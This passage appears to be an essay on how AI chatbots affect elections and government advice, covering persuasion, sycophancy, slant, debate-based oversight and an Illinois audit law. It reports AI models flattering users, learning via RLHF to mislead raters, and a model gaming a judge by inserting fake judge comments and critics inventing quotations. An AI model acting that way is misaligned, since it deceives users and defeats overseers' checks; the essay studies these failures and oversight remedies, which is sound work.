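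A chatbot that persuades some of the people it talks to may still gain a campaign few votes, because few voters will talk to it. Suppose a campaign texts all four million voters in a state, and 1 percent of them, or 40,000 people, have a full conversation with its chatbot. If the conversation wins over 3 percent of those people, the campaign gains 1,200 votes. If only a third of that effect lasts until election day, it gains 400, or one vote for every 10,000 voters.

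Opponents can use chatbots too. When Chong and Druckman gave people strong arguments on both sides of an issue, the effects largely cancelled out, and the effects of two equally persuasive chatbots might too. Studies disagree on whether conversation adds to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones designed to make people think harder were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In Hackenburg's 2025 British study, conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. The results may differ because the chatbots in the British study used the extra time to supply more facts.

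Simon and Altay's broadest argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)* is that concentrating on AI distracts people from more basic threats to elections, such as stopping citizens from voting or attacking the integrity of the count. Politicians and officials do these things themselves, and a voter whom an official has removed from the register can't vote, however well informed she is.

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that people already choose to talk to chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13 percent of eligible British voters used one to get information relevant to their vote before the 2024 general election. If 13 percent of the voters in the four-million-voter example had the conversation, the lasting gain would be 5,200 votes instead of 400. A campaign can't easily get that many voters to have the conversation, but the company that runs a popular chatbot could. Hackenburg and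 colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access to persuasive AI, its developers could influence the result by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. One of their sources is a company's own case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports are evidence that campaigns use the tools. To find out whether the tools change votes, researchers would need to randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, as Kalla and Broockman did with leaflets and canvassers.

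### Answers that agree with the user

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are using one that has no instructions to persuade them, but it may still influence them by telling them what they want to hear, as a pandering politician does. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions.

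In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with people made their political views more extreme and made them more confident in those views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, 2025). The agreeable chatbot made people more extreme mainly by giving them facts on only one side.

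Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them and thought it was unbiased, but thought the one that challenged them was highly biased. This makes flattery harder to guard against than open persuasion. A Democrat who hears a case for Trump has a reason to be suspicious, but few people look for mistakes in an answer that confirms what they already believe.

Outside politics, Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven AI models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more.

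These studies measured opinions and intentions soon after a conversation. Whether years of such conversations would drive citizens further apart, as some fear, depends on how often they discuss politics with a chatbot and what else they hear.

### Answers that lean one way

A chatbot can also favour one side whoever is asking. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 AI models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Respondents saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The study measured how answers looked to readers, and an answer can look slanted because the facts favour one side.

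There is some evidence that an AI model's slant changes opinions even when nobody intends it to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with AI models that had no instructions to persuade them. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 percentage points before the conversations to 4.6 afterward, though a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

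In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to give opinions on unfamiliar political topics and, acting as a mayor, to divide money between services such as education and public safety. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. Those with a liberal or conservative chatbot moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Real officials might ask an AI system for help with tasks similar to the mayor's, though a real mayor would know more about her city and have other advisers.

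### Ministers and officials who consult AI

Some politicians already consult AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

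If a minister consulted the same chatbot that her officials had used to draft their advice, its agreement with them would be weak evidence that they were right, because it wouldn't be an independent opinion. A chatbot that flatters its users could also repeat the minister's own opinion to her with better arguments.

Governments have made these tools widely available to their staff. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in 2024, but announced in September 2025 that it would offer the tool to thousands of them. Estimates of time saved don't show whether AI changed the advice that officials gave or the decisions that politicians made.

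Voters have been much less willing to elect AI itself. *Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI-driven candidates and parties, records 179 votes for a British candidacy called AI Steve and 327 for VIC, a chatbot that a human candidate represented in a mayoral election. But Team Mirai, a Japanese party that grew out of a campaign known as AI Anno, won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026.

In October 2025, a local safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, relying on police advice that contained an AI mistake. The report from West Midlands Police mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but that match never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that his force didn't use AI, but in January 2026 he admitted that the false match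 had come from Copilot. He retired days later.

The ban might have gone ahead without the invented match. The police inspectorate found several other errors in the force's evidence and concluded that officers had looked for information to support a ban they already favoured. An AI system that supplies plausible claims on request makes that easier. Anyone could have caught this error by looking at a list of past matches, but a false claim about how a crowd was likely to behave would have been much harder to check.

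## Checking an AI adviser that knows more than its user

When a chatbot user can't settle a claim by consulting a record, such as a list of past matches, they need some of the things that let a voter rely on a politician: shared aims, checks, penalties, rivals, visible results, and the power to dismiss an adviser who fails. These all work differently when the adviser is an AI system.

### What carries over from human advisers

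Californian drivers could guess what insurers wanted because they knew how insurers make money. It is harder to make this kind of guess about a chatbot. Training can make it flatter people, and the company running it can give it instructions that users never see. Yet it may seem to have no reason to mislead anyone, because it has no salary or career. The Americans in Lin's experiment thought their chatbot was neutral.

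Users can partly make up for knowing less than an AI adviser by testing it. If a ministry gives a system 1,000 questions with known answers and it gets 920 right, its accuracy on similar questions is very probably between 90 and 94 percent. By comparison, an official who was right in 18 of 20 past cases might have a true accuracy of anything from about 70 to 99 percent. The ministry can also ask the system about the same tax 500 times as a left-wing user and 500 times as a right-wing one. If the answers change with the user's politics, the system is flattering its users. This test would not work on an official, who would notice the repeated question.

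A ministry most needs advice on questions nobody has answered yet, but it can't test an AI adviser on those questions. A system that gives excellent advice on ordinary dams may give poor advice on a new kind of dam. Tests are also less useful if a system can recognise them and behaves differently in real use.

An AI adviser can be penalized for false answers only through its training or through the company that runs it. During training, developers can give low scores to answers that raters judge false, which affects what the system later tells all its users. But raters can penalize only the errors they notice. Once the system is in use, a voter who catches it in a lie can't penalize the system itself, though the company may lose her as a customer.

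Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose fifty American states each ask an engineer whether a new kind of bridge joint is safe, and each engineer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly saying yes. If the engineers work independently, two or three states will get it wrong on average, and the others can warn them. If all fifty states instead rely on one answer from an AI system with the same error rate, they will usually all be right, but there is a 5 percent chance that they will all be wrong and no state will be able to warn the others.

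Visible results help people check an AI adviser as much as they help voters check a politician, and are equally limited when they take decades to appear. An AI is easier to dismiss than a politician at first, since anyone can switch to another chatbot in a minute and a developer can withdraw a faulty model from all its users at once. Dismissal is harder for a ministry that has built its work around one system, because it would be more like closing a department than dismissing an official.

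### Training on approval

Training an AI system on people's ratings can make it better at misleading them, as well as flattering them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that such training made a model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. This happened without anyone telling the model to deceive people, because convincing wrong answers earned good ratings.

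A later experiment followed this process through a long training run, with a weaker AI model in place of the human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution eight times and voted on whether the final answer was right. The share of yes votes was the reward. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

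The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers began to fall. The model had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and labeled some problems as flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

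A ministry without an answer key would have seen only the rising approval. It would not have known when to stop training.

### How debate between AI systems works

*Scalable oversight* means methods for letting people judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. One of the best-known proposals is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested when they were at OpenAI. It works like this:

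1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems, usually copies of one model, defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and the developer uses these results to train the model.

Training a model to debate itself is based on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the model should learn to argue honestly, because honest arguments would win.

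Suppose two AI systems disagree about how thick a reactor pipe will be in 40 years. The calculation has 1,024 steps, too many for a legislator to check. The systems agree on the pipe's thickness today, so she asks each for its figure halfway through. If the two figures match, there is an error in the second half, and if they differ, there is one in the first. She then asks for the figure halfway through that half, and so on. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten questions only one step is left, which she or an engineer she trusts can check.

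Irving and colleagues expressed this idea through an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. A judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can examine one adviser's answer to settle any question in a class called NP, where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check, like a completed sudoku. If she instead hears a debate between perfect debaters, she can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. That class is thought to be much larger, and it includes questions such as who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly.

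In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing systems chose which pixels it saw.

Real arguments seldom divide into steps as neatly as a calculation does. A dishonest system might give an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the false step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes rules that favor the side arguing for the correct answer, even with limited computing time. But its proof covers precisely defined problems, and few questions before a parliament are precisely defined.

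### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers can test debate today by using judges that know less than the debaters or are less capable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied judges that could see everything but were less capable than the debaters. For these judges, debate didn't consistently beat answering alone.

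Khan's judges faced an information gap, which the debaters could close by quoting the text, while Kenton's judges faced something closer to an expertise gap. Competition between human advisers also works better against an information gap than an expertise gap.

A single AI adviser can be worse than none. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed with a single adviser more often when it was more capable. Because the researchers had told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate.

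Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The stronger model always defended its own answer, and in the debates a critic could agree or object. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

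| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The three large gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection without testing it. Letting the two sides answer each other worked no better than a single criticism.

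These results suggest that before relying on debate, a ministry could test it on questions with known answers to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a computer could check.

In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false belief about their subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between a true claim and a false one, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one of the claims. Weaker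 AI models also acted as judges.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Small groups of people, by majority vote | Debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
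| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Only about 90 people judged alone after a debate on the claim they were asked about, so their 57.6 percent accuracy isn't reliably better than chance. They also started well below 50 percent, so they had more room to improve than people with a single adviser. The groups that voted are better evidence, because 62.5 percent accuracy is useful and voting takes little effort. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help.

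Confident people were also more likely to be right. Among those at least 85 percent confident after a debate, 75 percent were right, compared with 61 percent overall. Only about a quarter of people were that confident.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether more AI judges would help, by giving judges opposing beliefs about each subject and letting them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5 percent of the time and wrong answers 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, they gave up correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58 to 64 percent but did not improve the accuracy of the panels of copies. A government that wants a second opinion on an AI system's advice should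 therefore get it from a different model.

All these experiments involve fairly small gaps in ability. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, including debate. Debate did best for a given gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method failed more often as the gap grew.

### Training with a critic

Debate may be more useful for preventing bad habits during training than for judging finished answers. In their maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model with a critic, using the same model for both parts. It first wrote a solution and then attacked one. If the judge gave the solution 75 percent of its votes, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

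The solver no longer learned to imitate the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it directly on the answer key. The gain is small, but accuracy then stayed close to its peak instead of falling. That stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

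In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, until the researchers limited how much it could write. It kept attacking correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because only attacks earned a reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply fixed much of the problem.

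Kenton and colleagues think that a model trained through debate will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do. They also found that a critic learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had worse results. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Maths problems also have definite answers, and nobody yet knows whether a critic would be as useful on a question such as how to reform pensions, where people disagree about what a good answer is.

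### Democracies have survived bad advisers before

Democracies have always had untrustworthy technical advisers. Experts exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics influence their advice, and politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. These failures have done serious harm, as the advice on babies' sleeping position did, but they haven't destroyed democratic government. An AI adviser with similar faults might not destroy it either.

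One reply is that no human adviser reaches so many people. A single AI system could help a minister, her officials, the journalists who question her and the opposition, so their agreement would be weak evidence that its advice was right. The system might also summarise her documents for her, and so affect which objections she saw. Researchers found the mistake about babies because they could go back to studies that didn't depend on the doctors' advice.

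Politicians may stop checking an AI adviser that is nearly always right, because a minister who verified everything would act more slowly than rivals who didn't. Once she was used to following the system's advice, it could mislead her without being unusually persuasive.

Which side is right depends largely on whether politicians can still follow a question with help from advisers who disagree. If they can, AI advisers are a familiar problem on a larger scale. But if events move too fast for anyone to understand, and doing nothing would be disastrous, a minister may have to accept advice they can't judge.

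### What the theory of delegation can say about AI

Economists have studied untrustworthy agents for decades, so their work might show how much harm to expect. They measure part of this harm as an *agency rent*, the extra an agent can get because the principal can't fully monitor him. If a mechanic would repair a car for $400 but charges $500 because the owner can't tell how long the work took, his rent is $100.

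Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method, has warned that people could gradually lose control to AI systems that seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), answered that this doesn't fit the research on agents. He thinks anyone who expects AI to differ radically from other agents should have to explain why.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined whether principal-agent research supports Hanson's view. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. In that scenario, the danger comes later, from what AI systems do with the influence they have built up. Principal-agent theory can explain what an employee is paid, but it can't explain his using the money to buy a gun and shoot his employer.

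The theory also rarely covers a principal who is less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched widely and asked specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its conclusions, so results about salesmen or managers may not apply to AI.

Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The legislators in the flood-barrier example know less than their director, but they know every budget he might ask for. Carlier and Davidson contrast this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. No contract would have forbidden this reaction, because nobody had thought of it.

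Economists can model this kind of ignorance, but some told Carlier and Davidson that the conclusions follow too directly from the assumptions to teach much. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand models also follow directly from their assumptions, yet those models are still useful.

The models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), argued that Hanson's reassurance depends on this, since human agents also betray their principals when nobody can stop them. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That seems too confident, since people may not notice the failures in time, or may keep using a system because their competitors do.

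Competition could keep AI's rents low, because copying a program is much easier than training another worker. The basic principal-agent framework may still be useful even if its existing results aren't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents, whether they work for people or for other AI systems, combine hidden information with conflicting aims, which is the problem the theory studies.

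### A state that has to check the developers

A government that regulates AI companies also knows less than the companies do. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, but don't require them to let anyone else check. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

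From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The company and the auditor can't have a financial stake in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the job. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but can black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It can black out the same details in the copy it sends to the state.

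This audit is verification in Lupia and McCubbins's sense, since a third party checks what the adviser claims, but it is weaker than a check by an experimenter with an answer key. A company still chooses and pays its auditor, and could look for a more lenient one the next year. The audit mainly establishes whether the company has followed the Act and its own safety plan, in which the company decides which capabilities count as dangerous. Unlike a drug company with a new drug, an AI company doesn't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

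Auditors may face an expertise gap too. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, points out that they will have to assess complex judgments about whether a model is safe and whether precautions work. An accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but no similar record shows how a model will behave next year. The Act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of such models. Many of those people have probably worked for the companies under audit.

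The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company that skips its audit, breaks its own plan or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for later violations. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. Delaying a new model could cost far more, so a company might still gain by lying. Bad publicity may worry companies more than the fines, which makes the published report important.

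The state will also hear from people inside the companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can't punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. This form of fire-alarm oversight may reveal problems that an annual audit would miss.

The companies had some influence on the rules. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, industry lobbyists urged legislators to follow other states' laws so that those laws would become a national standard in practice. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5. A common standard lets auditors and officials in different states learn from each other, but a risk the first state overlooked may go unnoticed in the others too.

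The Act covers only catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Act would not cover a chatbot that gave slanted advice to every voter in Illinois.
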